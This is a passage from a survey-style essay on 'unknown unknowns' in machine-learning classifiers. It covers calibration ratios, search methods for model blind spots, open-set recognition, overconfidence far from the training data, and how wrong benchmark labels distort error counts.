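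Maurer and Bennette answer that users can plan for expected errors. This works when losses can be pooled. A bank that approves 10,000 payments at 0.98 confidence can set money aside for about 200 mistakes. It works much less well for a student when a model wrongly predicts that they will pass, because correct statistics about other students don't help that student.

Planning also requires users to respond in proportion to the scores, which a system that accepts everything above a threshold does not do. The plain count is therefore better for estimating how much harm a model will do. SDR is better for judging whether the model's scores can be trusted, or whether a search has learned anything about where the model fails.

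### Overconfidence that averages out

An SDR of 1 can also result when overconfidence in one group offsets underconfidence in another. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions for each of two groups, all with a confidence of 0.85, and gets 25 wrong in the first group and five in the second. The scores predict 30 errors in total and the model makes 30, so its overall SDR is 1, but the SDR is 1.67 for the first group and 0.33 for the second. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it applies only to models with an SDR above 1. In medical statistics, *Calibration* ranks comparing the average predicted risk with the overall event rate as the least stringent of four levels of calibration, and an SDR from a random sample makes the same comparison.

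How often this happens in practice is harder to establish. Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that modern image and language classifiers give the same score to inputs with different chances of error, notably when the data differ from the training data. *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data* (2026) compared confidence and accuracy in twelve groups defined by ethnicity and education. Overconfidence ranged from 1.7 to 11.6 percentage points, or SDRs of about 1.04 to 1.26. Underconfidence in one group therefore could not offset overconfidence in another, but an overall figure would still have understated overconfidence in the worst-off group.

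The SDR also depends on the mix of queries. A model might be calibrated at 0.70 but wrong 10% of the time at 0.95. On 100 queries at 0.95, it should make 10 errors against a predicted 5, for an SDR of 2. If half the queries are at 0.70 instead, the same model should make 20 errors against a predicted 17.5, and the SDR falls to 1.14. *Can we trust the standardized mortality ratio?* shows that the ratio the SDR is based on has the same weakness, since a hospital's figure can change with its mix of patients while the death rate for each type of patient stays the same. Two SDRs can therefore be used to compare models only if the queries had a similar mix.

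One remedy is to calculate SDR separately for each group, but this soon leaves too little data in each. A hundred queries divided evenly among ten groups leave ten per group. At an average confidence of 0.85, the expected number of errors in each group is 1.5, so three errors are enough for an SDR of 2.

Someone also has to name the groups. Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) write in *MCGrad* that industry has made little use of methods that calibrate scores within groups, partly because practitioners often struggle to specify the groups. *Clustered Calibration* (2025) adds that such methods can overlook any group that nobody chose in advance. For example, a tester who compared cats with dogs, or indoor with outdoor photographs, could easily miss the white dogs.

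## Looking for gaps in what the model has learned

Under the third definition, an unknown unknown is something about the world that the model never learned, and individual errors are the results of that gap. If a model calls one white dog a cat with 0.97 confidence, it will probably do the same with the next white dog. Researchers who favour this definition want to find the gap that causes both mistakes.

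The gap can be a region of inputs, such as white dogs, to which the model assigns the wrong label even though the right one is available. It can also be a class the model has no label for, such as horses when its only labels are cat, dog and toad.

### Sorting predictions into groups

Lakkaraju and colleagues search for regions where errors are concentrated, and their method depends on two assumptions. Errors caused by biased training data must lie close together, and the features available to the tester must distinguish them from correct predictions, even though the model failed to use those features. If a tester knew only the file size of each photograph, finding one misclassified white dog would not help to find another, and no search could do better than picking photographs at random.

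The method first sorts the confident predictions into groups:

1. A standard data-mining program lists patterns that many inputs share. For film reviews, a pattern might be "contains 'charming' and does not contain 'dull'".
2. Each pattern gets a cost. The cost is low if the inputs that fit the pattern resemble each other, have similar confidence scores and differ from the inputs of other patterns. Short patterns also cost less than long ones.
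3. The algorithm picks the pattern that covers the most inputs per unit of cost, sets those inputs aside and repeats until it has covered everything.
4. An input that fits several of the chosen patterns goes to the group with the nearest centre.

The method picks patterns one at a time because nobody knows an efficient way to find the set with the lowest total weight. With N inputs, the total weight of the set it picks is at most about ln N times the minimum, or about seven times for 1,000 inputs.

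The confidence scores matter here because the tester cannot see inside the model. If two reviews contain similar words and get similar scores, the model probably classified them on a similar basis, so an error on one makes an error on the other more likely. Lakkaraju and colleagues concede that this isn't always true.

To test whether errors really gather in a few groups, they measured the entropy of the errors. If group p contains a share sₚ of all the errors, the entropy is

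H = −Σₚ sₚ log₂ sₚ.

Suppose there are 16 errors and four groups. The entropy is 2 bits if each group contains four errors and 0 if one group contains all 16. A split of 11, 3, 1 and 1 gives 1.32 bits, 34% below the even split. In the experiments, the entropy was about 32–37% lower than when the researchers randomly shuffled the same inputs among groups of the same sizes.

Some of this concentration would appear even without blind spots. Predictions in the same group have similar confidence, and a calibrated model errs more often at a confidence of 0.66 than at 0.95. But this probably isn't the whole explanation, because groups based on confidence alone had much higher entropy. A more serious limitation is that the researchers created the gaps themselves, so the result doesn't show that errors usually cluster.

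### Choosing the next group to query

The second half of the method treats the groups like a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, which statisticians call a multi-armed bandit problem. After one query from each group, the algorithm always picks the group with the highest value of

average utility + √(2 log N / Nᵢ),

where Nᵢ is the number of queries from group i so far and N is the total for all groups. The second term is large for groups that the algorithm has rarely tried, so a group that starts with a correct prediction gets another chance.

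Each error found leaves fewer in the group, whereas a slot machine's odds stay the same. Suppose a group has ten images, five of them errors, and the first four queries all find errors. The average so far is 100%, but only one of the six remaining images is an error. The algorithm therefore gives older results less weight. Each result's weight is the number of images left now divided by the number left just after that query, so the first result counts for 6/9, or about 0.67, and the latest for 1. Both the average and the query counts in the formula use these weights.

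Given the same groups, this rule lost less utility than the other bandit algorithms on three of the four datasets. On the Amazon reviews, an existing method that discounts old results at a fixed rate did slightly better, but its performance depended on choosing a good rate.

### Three complaints about counting errors equally

Every error found in this search earns the same reward, apart from the cost of the label. Bansal and Weld make three complaints about that:

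- An error that is almost identical to earlier ones earns as much as the first error from a new blind spot.
- Five errors from one corner of a blind spot earn as much as five that show how far it extends.
- An error on a very rare kind of input earns as much as one in a region where many inputs fall.

The bandit search makes the first problem worse because it returns to groups where it has already found errors. When Bansal and Weld ran an ideal version of it on photographs of cats and dogs, most of the first five errors were tabby cats near something like a cage. The training data lacked black cats, so the search had apparently found a weakness that nobody had planted, and then kept sampling it.

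Their alternative rewards a set of errors for how well it covers the test inputs. If S is the set of errors found and c_x is the model's confidence on test input x, the utility is

U = Σₓ c_x · max_{q∈S} sim(x, q),

where sim(x, q) is the similarity between x and error q. It is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. Each test input therefore counts according to its most similar error.

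For example, suppose a model labels three white dogs and three brown dogs as cats, each with a confidence of 0.9. The similarity between two dogs is 0.9 if they are the same colour and 0.1 if they are not. Finding one white dog gives a utility of 0.9 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 2.79. Finding a second white dog adds only 0.09, because the first already covers it almost completely. Finding a brown dog instead would add 2.25. A plain count of errors would add 1 for each dog found.

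This measure has diminishing returns, meaning that an error never adds more to a larger set of queries than to a smaller set contained in it. The proof starts with a single test input x. A new error s adds something for x only if it is more similar to x than every error found before, and the amount it adds is the difference between its similarity and the previous highest. Finding more errors first can raise that previous highest but never lower it, so the amount s adds can shrink but never grow. The same is true of the confidence-weighted sum over all test inputs. A query that turns out to be a correct prediction adds nothing to either set.

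Finding the best set of queries is intractable even for someone who knows where all the errors are. But because of diminishing returns, that person could pick the most valuable error at each step and be guaranteed at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible utility.

In practice, no one knows in advance where the errors are, so Bansal and Weld's method estimates the chance of an error in each cluster of similar inputs. It bases the initial estimate on the confidence scores and updates it with the query results. If the initial estimate is 0.2 with a weight of two queries, and three queries find two errors, the new estimate is (2 × 0.2 + 2) / (2 + 3) = 0.48. The method then queries the input with the highest expected gain in coverage.

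Bansal and Weld report that their method achieves "within 60.9%" of an upper bound, meaning that it reached 60.9% of the bound on average across four datasets. The bound is the utility of the step-by-step search by someone who knows all the errors. The method averaged 63.1% of it for subjective and objective sentences, 58.8% for film reviews, 73.5% for Amazon reviews and 48.3% for cats and dogs. The 60.9% is not a share of the errors, the blind spots or the best possible utility. The informed search is only guaranteed to reach 63% of the best possible utility, so in the worst case 60.9% of the bound would be about 38% of the best possible utility.

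### Does coverage reward the right errors?

Bansal and Weld's search achieved higher coverage in their experiments than querying the least confident predictions first. Maurer and Bennette found the opposite on all four datasets. They repeated the comparison on many random samples and used a deeper network for the photographs. Differences like these may explain part of the conflict.

Their explanation is that the formula uses the confidence of the covered inputs, and the error's own confidence hardly matters. Suppose an error has ten neighbours, each with a confidence of 0.95 and a similarity of 0.9 to the error. The neighbours contribute 10 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 8.55. If the error's own confidence is 0.66, the total is 9.21. If it is 0.99, the total is 9.54, less than 4% more. Errors at 0.66 are much easier to find, so a search that collects many of them can score higher.

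This matters most to someone looking for overconfidence, as Maurer and Bennette are. A tester who wants to locate gaps in what the model has learned could argue that an error at 0.66 confidence is as useful as one at 0.99.

The formula has another weakness that is harder to defend from that point of view. It adds up coverage over all test inputs, including those the model gets right. A single chance error surrounded by a thousand correct predictions can therefore score higher than an error in a small region where the model is always wrong. Bansal and Weld assume that a discovered error explains the model's behaviour nearby, but the formula doesn't depend on whether the model fails there too. They note that correct predictions could help mark the edge of a blind spot, but their measure gives no credit for finding them.

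### Describing a gap in words

Someone with a list of errors still has to work out what they have in common. In *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) asked crowd workers to help with this for models that recognize indoor scenes. In one of their examples, a model classified a kitchen as a conference room.

In one task, the workers listed the objects a person needs to see to recognize the room, in this case a microwave, an oven, a counter and a sink. In the other, they looked at a map of the pixels that most influenced the prediction and named what was there, a chair and the ceiling. Comparing the two lists gives a description of the gap, for example that the model mistakes kitchens for conference rooms because it misses the oven. A program then flags other confident predictions in the same group of similar images as likely errors of the same kind.

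The researchers tested this method on nine gaps they had created by choosing the training images, such as kitchens without ovens. It beat Lakkaraju and colleagues' search by 31% on a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were real errors with the share of all errors that were flagged. For one network and the gaps that involved a missing object, however, it found only 53% of the errors, compared with 63% for the older search, although more of the images it flagged were real errors (71% compared with 55%).

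Results also varied widely between gaps. When the model was trained without sofas, the method found all 98 of the resulting errors on living rooms and raised no false alarms. For conference rooms and the concept "woman at table", it found a quarter of the 16 errors, and more than 90% of the images it flagged were false alarms.

A description such as "misses the oven" is an inference. People consider the oven important and the influential pixels lie elsewhere, but the model might still have been wrong if it had used the oven. The researchers could check the descriptions of the gaps they created because they knew what was missing from the training data. For other errors, such as hospital rooms classified as bathrooms because of a sink and a counter, the description is a plausible hypothesis. It is still more useful to developers than a folder of images because it helps them decide which pictures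 to collect next. Galici and colleagues looked for similar descriptions in models that predict student success. They traced the weak spots to students who were too rare in the training data, and interviewed instructors to find out whether the descriptions were informative.

### Classes that are missing from the list

In *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence*, Dietterich (2017) defines unknown unknowns as the "unmodeled aspects of the world". This definition mentions neither a wrong label nor a confidence score. He gives two reasons why no model can include everything. First, nobody can list every condition that matters. For example, a car will start only if there is no potato in the tail pipe. Second, a more complete model would be more complex and would need far more training data to reach the same accuracy.

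Dietterich's group ran into the problem with a system that identifies insects from freshwater streams. They trained it on 54 kinds of insect, and it did well on test images of those kinds. But real stream samples also contain leaves, twigs and other species, and the system had to assign each of them to one of the 54. A longer list would not have solved this, because there are about 76,000 freshwater insect species worldwide (Dietterich, 2024, *AI in Open Worlds*).

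Dietterich writes that unfamiliar objects sometimes get low confidence. His group tried rejecting every prediction below a confidence threshold. When they set the threshold so that the two error rates were equal, the system rejected more than 20% of the familiar insects and accepted more than 20% of the unfamiliar objects, which is too many mistakes for practical use. Most of the unfamiliar objects still scored low enough for rejection, so a missing class often produces known unknowns.

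Open-set recognition is the field that builds classifiers able to answer "none of these". One approach screens each input with a separate program that measures how much the input differs from the training data. Dietterich's group tried this on letters, with A and B as the familiar classes and C to Z as the new ones. To miss fewer than 5% of the new letters, the program had to reject half of the As and Bs.

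Dietterich's 2024 update showed partial progress. In one experiment with 80 familiar and 20 new classes of image, measuring distances between a neural network's internal features was no better than guessing at telling new from familiar. The confidence score did better: it was higher for the familiar image in about 67% of random pairs of one familiar and one new image. For the largest raw output, before softmax, the figure was 72%, and on other benchmarks it ranged from 73% to 91%.

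Softmax discards the overall size of the raw numbers and keeps only their differences, so 3, 1 and 0 give the same confidence (0.844) as 13, 11 and 10. According to Dietterich, a network learns to detect features of the familiar classes, such as an animal's ears, and new objects trigger fewer of these detectors, so all the raw numbers stay small. Because the network detects missing familiar features but not new ones, it would still classify an elephant with wings as an elephant. He also reports that some new classes fall among the familiar ones in the network's internal representation, where the size of the raw numbers cannot distinguish them.

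Dietterich expects large models trained on very broad data to help, because they can represent almost anything that people know about. A newly designed scooter would still be new to such a model, but the model should have the features to tell it apart from a bicycle. He adds that what these models have learned may be unreliable.

### One name for several problems

*Model Rectification via Unknown Unknowns Extraction from Deployment Samples* (Abrahao, Wang and colleagues, 2021) defines unknown unknowns as examples from "hidden classes" that the classifier has not learned. It treats finding them as the same problem as open-set recognition and as detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which are unlike the training data. But its examples include a black dog that a model trained on white dogs and black cats labels as a cat. Dogs are already one of the model's classes, so the paper uses "hidden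 class" for an unlearned part of a known class as well as for a missing class.

Their method needs no oracle. It takes a random sample of unlabelled inputs from where the model is in use and gives them all one extra label. It then trains and tests the classifier on rotating parts of the combined data. A familiar input in the sample should be reassigned to its own class, because it resembles the training examples there. Inputs that keep the extra label count as unknown. The procedure doesn't use confidence, so it also finds hidden-class inputs that the original model was unsure about. Their mathematical guarantee requires the hidden class to be far enough from the known ones.

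*Unsupervised Unknown Unknown Detection in Active Learning* (Rajendran, Espinoza and colleagues, 2023) combines the two ideas by flagging inputs that the model classifies with high confidence and that are far from the average of the training data. In a test on 759 deliberately difficult photographs, this rule flagged between 56 and 122, depending on the thresholds. The rule doesn't check whether a flagged prediction is wrong. The photographs showed things such as ladybugs, which were among the model's 15 classes, so the experiment provides little evidence about missing classes.

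Rajendran and colleagues also describe out-of-distribution inputs as a subset of the model's confident errors. Dietterich's insect example contradicts this, because the model assigned low confidence to many of the unfamiliar objects.

### Classes hidden in the training labels

The training data can also contain examples of a missing class under the wrong label. *Exploratory Machine Learning with Unknown Unknowns* (Zhang, Zhao and Zhou, 2020) gives the example of a community health centre that trains a model on its records of patients with a cough and breathing trouble. Because the centre has no CT scanner, its doctors have recorded the lung cancer patients as having asthma or pneumonia, and the model learns only those two diseases.

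Zhang and colleagues assume that high-confidence predictions are safe and look for the hidden class among the uncertain ones, which reverses the premise of the other definitions. A search like the one by Lakkaraju and colleagues requires informative features and an oracle that knows the true label. A health centre has neither, because its information is not enough to tell lung cancer from asthma, and a doctor who sees only the same records could not supply the true label. Confident errors would therefore be impossible to find, so Zhang and colleagues assume there are none to make the problem solvable.

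If the model does badly, the method is to pay for several candidate types of extra information on some patients and keep the one that best reduces the uncertainty. A CT scan, for example, might show that the uncertain cases include a third group. The original model's confident predictions are kept, and a second model uses the scan to predict only the remaining cases.

This works for lung cancer patients whose symptoms fall between those of asthma and pneumonia, but it fails for those who look like typical asthma patients. Their records list asthma, the model predicts asthma with high confidence, and nobody orders a scan. These predictions are unknown unknowns by the threshold definition, but a comparison with the recorded labels would count all of them as correct.

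### When no label is right

When the cat, dog and toad model is given a horse, any label it predicts will be wrong, so the first condition of the threshold definition is always met. Whether the prediction is an unknown unknown then depends only on the confidence score. One could also argue that the definition assumes the true label is one the model can choose, and so doesn't apply to horses.

If a tester does count them, the result depends on which pictures the tester includes. The model cannot label a horse correctly, so at best it can report low confidence. Including such pictures also strongly affects ratios. If the model's average confidence on them is 0.8, the expected error rate is 20% but the actual rate is 100%, which gives an SDR of 5.

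Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* that models can be extremely confident about images that show nothing recognizable. They started from random images, changed them at random and kept the changes that raised a network's confidence. In fewer than 50 rounds, this produced images that looked like static or abstract patterns, but that a network trained to read handwritten digits classified as particular digits with 99.99% confidence. When they retrained the network to recognize these images as fakes, the same procedure soon found new ones that fooled it.

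A network trained on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 rounds, the median confidence was only 21.59%, although images for 45 classes reached 99% or more. Images built from regular patterns produced much higher confidence, with a median of 88.11% after 5,000 rounds. Many of these shared features with the class. The "baseball", for example, had red stitching on a white background. "Baseball" may be a better answer for such an image than any other label on the list, so it is less obvious that every label is wrong.

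These images came from a deliberate search, so they can't be used to estimate how often a model would encounter one by accident. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved a more general result about networks built from ReLUs, a common component that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Under a mild condition on the network, multiplying almost any input by larger and larger numbers makes the network's confidence in some label approach 1.

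The proof uses the fact that such a network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions and computes a linear function in each. An input that keeps growing in the same direction eventually enters one region and stays there. From then on, the raw number for label k is

zₖ = α·sₖ + aₖ,

where α is the multiplier and sₖ and aₖ are fixed. The label with the largest slope sₖ pulls further and further ahead. With two labels, slopes of 2 and 1 and no constants, the confidence is 0.73 at α = 1 and 0.993 at α = 5. Nothing about the input has become more like the winning class. Hein and colleagues also prove that another type of network, which compares inputs with stored examples, gives all labels nearly equal probability far from the data, so the problem comes from the architecture.

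The theorem does not fully carry over to images, because pixel values are bounded. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) notes that this rules out arbitrarily high confidence. Confidence can still be very high, however. Hein and colleagues multiplied random noise until their networks were 99.9% confident, then clipped the pixels back to the permitted range. The networks were still more than 95% confident on between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images.

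Confidence on ordinary unfamiliar images was lower and varied widely:

| The network learned | The test images showed | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| handwritten digits | handwritten letters | 0.821 |
| handwritten digits | clothing | 0.654 |
| handwritten digits | greyscale photographs | 0.492 |
| handwritten digits | smoothed noise | 0.463 |
| 10 kinds of object | house numbers | 0.800 |
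| 10 kinds of object | smoothed noise | 0.825 |
| 100 kinds of object | smoothed noise | 0.614 |

With a threshold of 0.65, the digit network's average prediction would count as an unknown unknown on handwritten letters but not on photographs, although the network has learned equally little about both.

Hein and colleagues then trained the networks to give low confidence on noise, including noise adjusted to raise their confidence. For the network trained to recognize 10 kinds of object, average confidence on noise fell from 0.825 to 0.100, the lowest value possible with ten labels, and accuracy on familiar images did not suffer. But its average confidence on photographs of 100 other kinds of object was 0.764 both before and after the training. The training therefore did not help with unfamiliar objects that resemble familiar ones, which are more likely than noise to turn up in practice.

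### Gaps without confident errors, and confident errors without gaps

The model that classifies by colour alone never learned that dogs come in colours other than black. This gap causes both the high-confidence error on the white dog and the low-confidence error on the mid-grey dog, but only the white dog is an unknown unknown by the threshold definition. Both errors matter to someone repairing the model, because training on dogs of all colours would probably correct them both.

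A model can also make confident errors when there is no gap in what it has learned. Suppose 95% of patients with certain symptoms have flu, 5% have something else, and nothing in their records tells them apart. A model that has learned this pattern perfectly predicts flu with 95% confidence for every patient and is wrong about 5% of them. More records of the same kind would not reduce these errors. A new blood test might, and Zhang and colleagues would then say that the information had been incomplete all along. Whether an error is due to chance therefore depends on which information the model could have had.

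A single error cannot show whether the model has a gap, and even a pattern among several errors is weak evidence. Five misclassified dogs might all be white, or all be lying down, or all be on grass, and with so many possible descriptions, one will often fit by chance. The tester needs new examples that fit the description. Suppose the model labels 20 new white dogs "cat" with an average confidence of 0.95. If each score accurately estimated the chance that the model was right about that dog, about one label would be wrong. All 20 are wrong, so the tester has found a gap.

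## Is the label really wrong?

The first condition of the threshold definition depends on the true label, but testers usually have only the recorded label, which a crowd worker may have chosen in a few seconds. A confident prediction that contradicts the recorded label is only an apparent unknown unknown until someone checks whether the model or the label is wrong.

### Confident learning

People who clean datasets look for the same disagreements, but they suspect the label. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turned this suspicion into a general method:

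1. A model computes probabilities for each item after training only on other items, so it cannot have memorized the label under examination.
2. For each class, the method averages the probability of that class over all items recorded as belonging to it. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. If an item's probability for a class other than its recorded one reaches that class's threshold, the method counts the item as mislabelled. If several classes reach their thresholds, it picks the most probable.

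Suppose photographs recorded as dogs have an average dog probability of 0.80, photographs recorded as cats have an average cat probability of 0.90, and these averages are the thresholds for each class. A photograph recorded as a cat with a dog probability of 0.84 counts as a dog mislabelled as a cat, but a photograph recorded as a dog with a cat probability of 0.84 does not count as mislabelled, because 0.84 is below the cat threshold. The separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about one class. With a single τ of 0.65, both photographs would be apparent unknown unknowns.

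The white dog's label is correct, but the model that classifies by colour gives "cat" a probability of 0.97, so confident learning would probably count the photograph as a mislabelled cat. A program that automatically replaced such labels would change this one to "cat", and a real unknown unknown would then be counted as a correct prediction.

People therefore have to check what the method flags. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, did this for ten widely used test sets. They showed each flagged item to five crowd workers (only a sample of the flagged items for the two largest sets) and counted the label as wrong if fewer than three workers chose it. The workers confirmed 51% of the flags on average, though the share varied widely:

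| Test set | Flagged | Confirmed as label errors | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 classes) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images in 10 classes) | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% |

From these checks, they estimated that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten sets were wrong, ranging from 0.15% for MNIST to 10% for a collection of sketches.

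The flags that the workers rejected are useful to anyone looking for unknown unknowns, because the workers upheld the recorded label while the model had strongly favoured another. One example was an airplane photographed from inside the cockpit. Not all of these cases are unknown unknowns, because the researchers flagged items by the gap between two probabilities rather than by a fixed threshold. But on CIFAR-10 and MNIST, where most labels were right, most of the items flagged as mislabelled were mistakes by the model.

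### Fifty real errors out of 320

Suppose a test set contains 10,000 items, 300 of them mislabelled. A model confidently gives the true label on 270 of the 300 and is unsure about the other 30. It also makes 50 confident errors on correctly labelled items. A tester who trusts the recorded labels will count 270 + 50 = 320 unknown unknowns, of which only 50, or about 16%, are real.

The share falls as models improve, because a better model makes fewer real errors and its predictions contradict more of the wrong labels. The third row of this table shows the example above, and the other rows show hypothetical models on the same test set.

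| Real confident errors | Wrong labels that the model confidently contradicts | Apparent unknown unknowns | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 200 | 800 | 75% |
| 160 | 240 | 400 | 40% |
| 50 | 270 | 320 | 16% |
| 10 | 290 | 300 | 3% |

Real errors fall by 98% from the first row to the last, but the apparent count falls by only 63%. A perfect model that was confident about everything would still have 300 apparent unknown unknowns.

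Wrong labels also inflate the SDR. If the confidence scores in the third row predict 50 errors, the model's true SDR is 1, but a tester who uses the recorded labels gets 320 / 50 = 6.4 and concludes that the model is badly overconfident.

Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured a similar effect on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which other researchers had relabelled from scratch. By the new labels, 11.1% of the original ones were wrong. The share was 28% among the images that ResNet-50, an older network, misclassified, and 61% among the 1,892 images that all 66 classifiers in one group misclassified. Many of the remaining images showed several objects, and only 11% were correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no classifier had named anything present. Guo counted errors at any level of confidence.

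Test sets built from models' failures are likely to have many wrong labels unless people check them. For ImageNet-A, one such set, annotators selected clear pictures of single objects from those the models had failed on. Guo estimates that 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, about the same as in ImageNet.

### What reviewers found when they checked

Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022), in *When does dough become a bagel?*, reviewed every apparent mistake a large image model made on about 20,000 ImageNet photographs. An earlier panel had listed all the labels it considered correct for each photograph, and the model still seemed wrong on 676. Five reviewers first judged the 221 predictions the panel had never assessed, discussed the ones they disagreed on, and voted. They then examined the remaining mistakes in detail.

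The panel decided that 298 of the 676 cases (44%) were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was correct, the case was unclear or the recorded label was wrong. In one case, the model had called a yellow car a taxi. The panel recognized a bridge in the background, looked up that city's taxis and found the same type of car with the same style of licence plate. The reviewers could see the model's prediction and its score, which may have made them more willing to accept it.

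That left 378 mistakes. The reviewers considered about 40% of them obvious to anyone who understood the classes, such as labelling dough a jigsaw puzzle. The others were subtler, such as confusing two breeds of large white dog.

Benchmarks for language models also contain wrong labels. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, cleaned samples from fifteen older benchmarks. They put each question to several models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model got wrong. They corrected wrong recorded answers and removed faulty questions, such as an arithmetic problem that began with ten cattle stalls and ended with twenty.

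Removing 27 of the 300 questions in SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, and correcting three answers cut the average number of errors per model from 18.8 to 4.3, so 77% of the apparent errors came from faults in the benchmark. The share was 48% for GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but only 5% for high-school maths and zero for two sets of program-generated logic puzzles. Because the share varies so much, the 16% in the example above would be a poor guess for any particular test set.

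The cleaning also revealed real model errors. One model was asked how many six-seat buses 4,422 students need. It correctly calculated 737, then rounded up to 738. People had tended to attribute the last few errors on such benchmarks to bad labels, so they could easily have dismissed this one.

The same thing has happened with research problems. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collected 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each with an expert's solution. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model with access to web search and its own scripts, at first seemed to get several of them wrong. When the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. The model's answer matched the corrected solution in every such case, and its final score was 49 out of 50.

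None of these three reviews applied a confidence threshold, so their figures cover apparent errors at all confidence levels. The share of real errors may be even lower among high-confidence apparent errors, because a model is likely to be confident when its prediction differs from a wrong label on an easy item.

The 2026 audit *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* counts grader errors separately from errors by the model and errors in the benchmark. In a grader error, an automatic grader rejects a correct answer, for example because of its mathematical form.

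### Errors that match a wrong label

A review that starts from disagreements between predictions and labels cannot find a prediction that matches a wrong label. Vendrow and colleagues therefore describe their counts of bad questions as a lower bound. In the example with 10,000 items, suppose the model had confidently repeated the wrong label on the last 30 mislabelled items. It would then have 80 real unknown unknowns, but even a flawless review of the 320 apparent ones would find only 50.

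This can happen because models learn the habits of the people who labelled their training data. Northcutt and colleagues compared 34 models on ImageNet photographs whose labels crowd workers had corrected. NASNet ranked first by the original labels but 29th by the corrected ones, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, went from last to first. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect, because it included only photographs for which the workers had accepted the label predicted by ResNet-50, and ResNet-18 is likely to predict the same label because it belongs to the same family.

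*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) reports a more suspicious case among reward models, which score the answers of other AI systems. One reward model agreed with 78% of the wrong labels Land detected, while its peers agreed with 38%. Land thinks the model may have seen the benchmark during training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. To find wrong labels, Land used a statistical method that estimates item difficulty and model ability together. Of the items it flagged, 81% were mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the rest.

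To look for hidden errors, a tester has to check a large random sample of confident predictions that agree with the recorded label. If 300 checks find no error, the tester can be 95% confident that their error rate is below about 1%. But if there are 9,000 such predictions, a 1% rate would mean 90 hidden errors, more than the 50 errors the tester can see.

Northcutt and colleagues had experts examine 1,000 ImageNet photographs that confident learning had not flagged, one from each class. The experts judged 16% of the labels to be wrong, which raised the estimated share of wrong labels in the whole set from 6% to nearly 20%. In more than half of the photographs in that 16%, both the recorded label and the model's suggestion were valid. Guo's figure is only 11.1%, partly because Guo counts a label as correct if the object is in the picture, whatever else is there.

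### When people disagree about the answer

Checking a label can show whether it is wrong only if competent people agree on the answer. The CATS4ML challenge, which Google Research announced in 2021, asked participants to search a public collection of photographs for unmanipulated images that people could interpret reliably but that models would confidently misclassify. An entry scored points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models.

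Ten people took part, and Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, report on the 10,668 different pairs of an image and a label that they submitted. The labels came from a list of 23, including "bird", "muffin" and "nurse". Two rounds of checking followed:

- In the first round, 19 raters from the United States, India and Canada looked at each pair and chose whether the label applied, did not apply or left them unsure.
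- In the second, 14 new raters from the United States and India looked at each of 8,326 pairs on which a model had contradicted the first-round majority or the raters had disagreed substantially. These raters saw a model's answer and judged whether it was correct.

The researchers combined the two rounds and accepted an answer if at least 66% of the raters supported it. The label clearly applied in 4,300 pairs and clearly did not apply in 2,264. The other 4,104 pairs, or 38.5% of the total, were ambiguous. Ordinary photographs are probably ambiguous less often, since participants were looking for images that would confuse models.

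The researchers then tested six models on the 6,564 clear pairs. At least one model was wrong on 4,780 of them, and all six were wrong on 710. The paper reports no confidence threshold for these errors, so some of the 710 may be known unknowns.

Even with the label "bird", more than half of the pairs were ambiguous. The difficult images included a painting of a bird, a team mascot and a whole roast chicken. Of the American raters, 92% said one drawing was a bird, while 86% of the Indian raters were unsure. The form of the question also affected the ratings. Of the pairs that went through both rounds, 35.8% changed category, although only 15 switched between a clear yes and a clear no.

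Google Research had complained that test sets leave out the ambiguity of the real world. The challenge collected many ambiguous images, but if people can't agree whether a roast chicken is a bird, a picture of one can't show that a model's answer is wrong.

### Votes, experts and label distributions

*From Ground Truth to Measurement*, a 2026 framework, distinguishes two reasons annotators disagree. They may have different beliefs about the right label, or they may apply their beliefs inconsistently. More votes can average out careless mistakes. If the annotators have different standards, more votes only measure the split more precisely, and the tester still has to decide what to count as the truth.

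Suppose a model confidently labels 100 film reviews "positive", and ten people vote on each. They agree unanimously with the model on 80 reviews and unanimously disagree on five. Another five reviews get six positive votes each, and the last ten get four. The number of errors depends on the standard:

| Standard of truth | Errors | Reviews counted |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 15 | 100 |
| Two-thirds majority, with the rest left out | 5 | 85 |
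| Expert panel that upholds the unanimous votes | 5 to 20 | 100 |
| Label distribution (each review counts by its share of negative votes) | 13 | 100 |

A majority vote treats a six-to-four split the same as a unanimous decision, so two changed votes can turn a confident, correct prediction into an unknown unknown. Training on majority labels can also encourage the high confidence that makes an error count as an unknown unknown. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that training on a single label per item forces models to express false confidence about ambiguous items.

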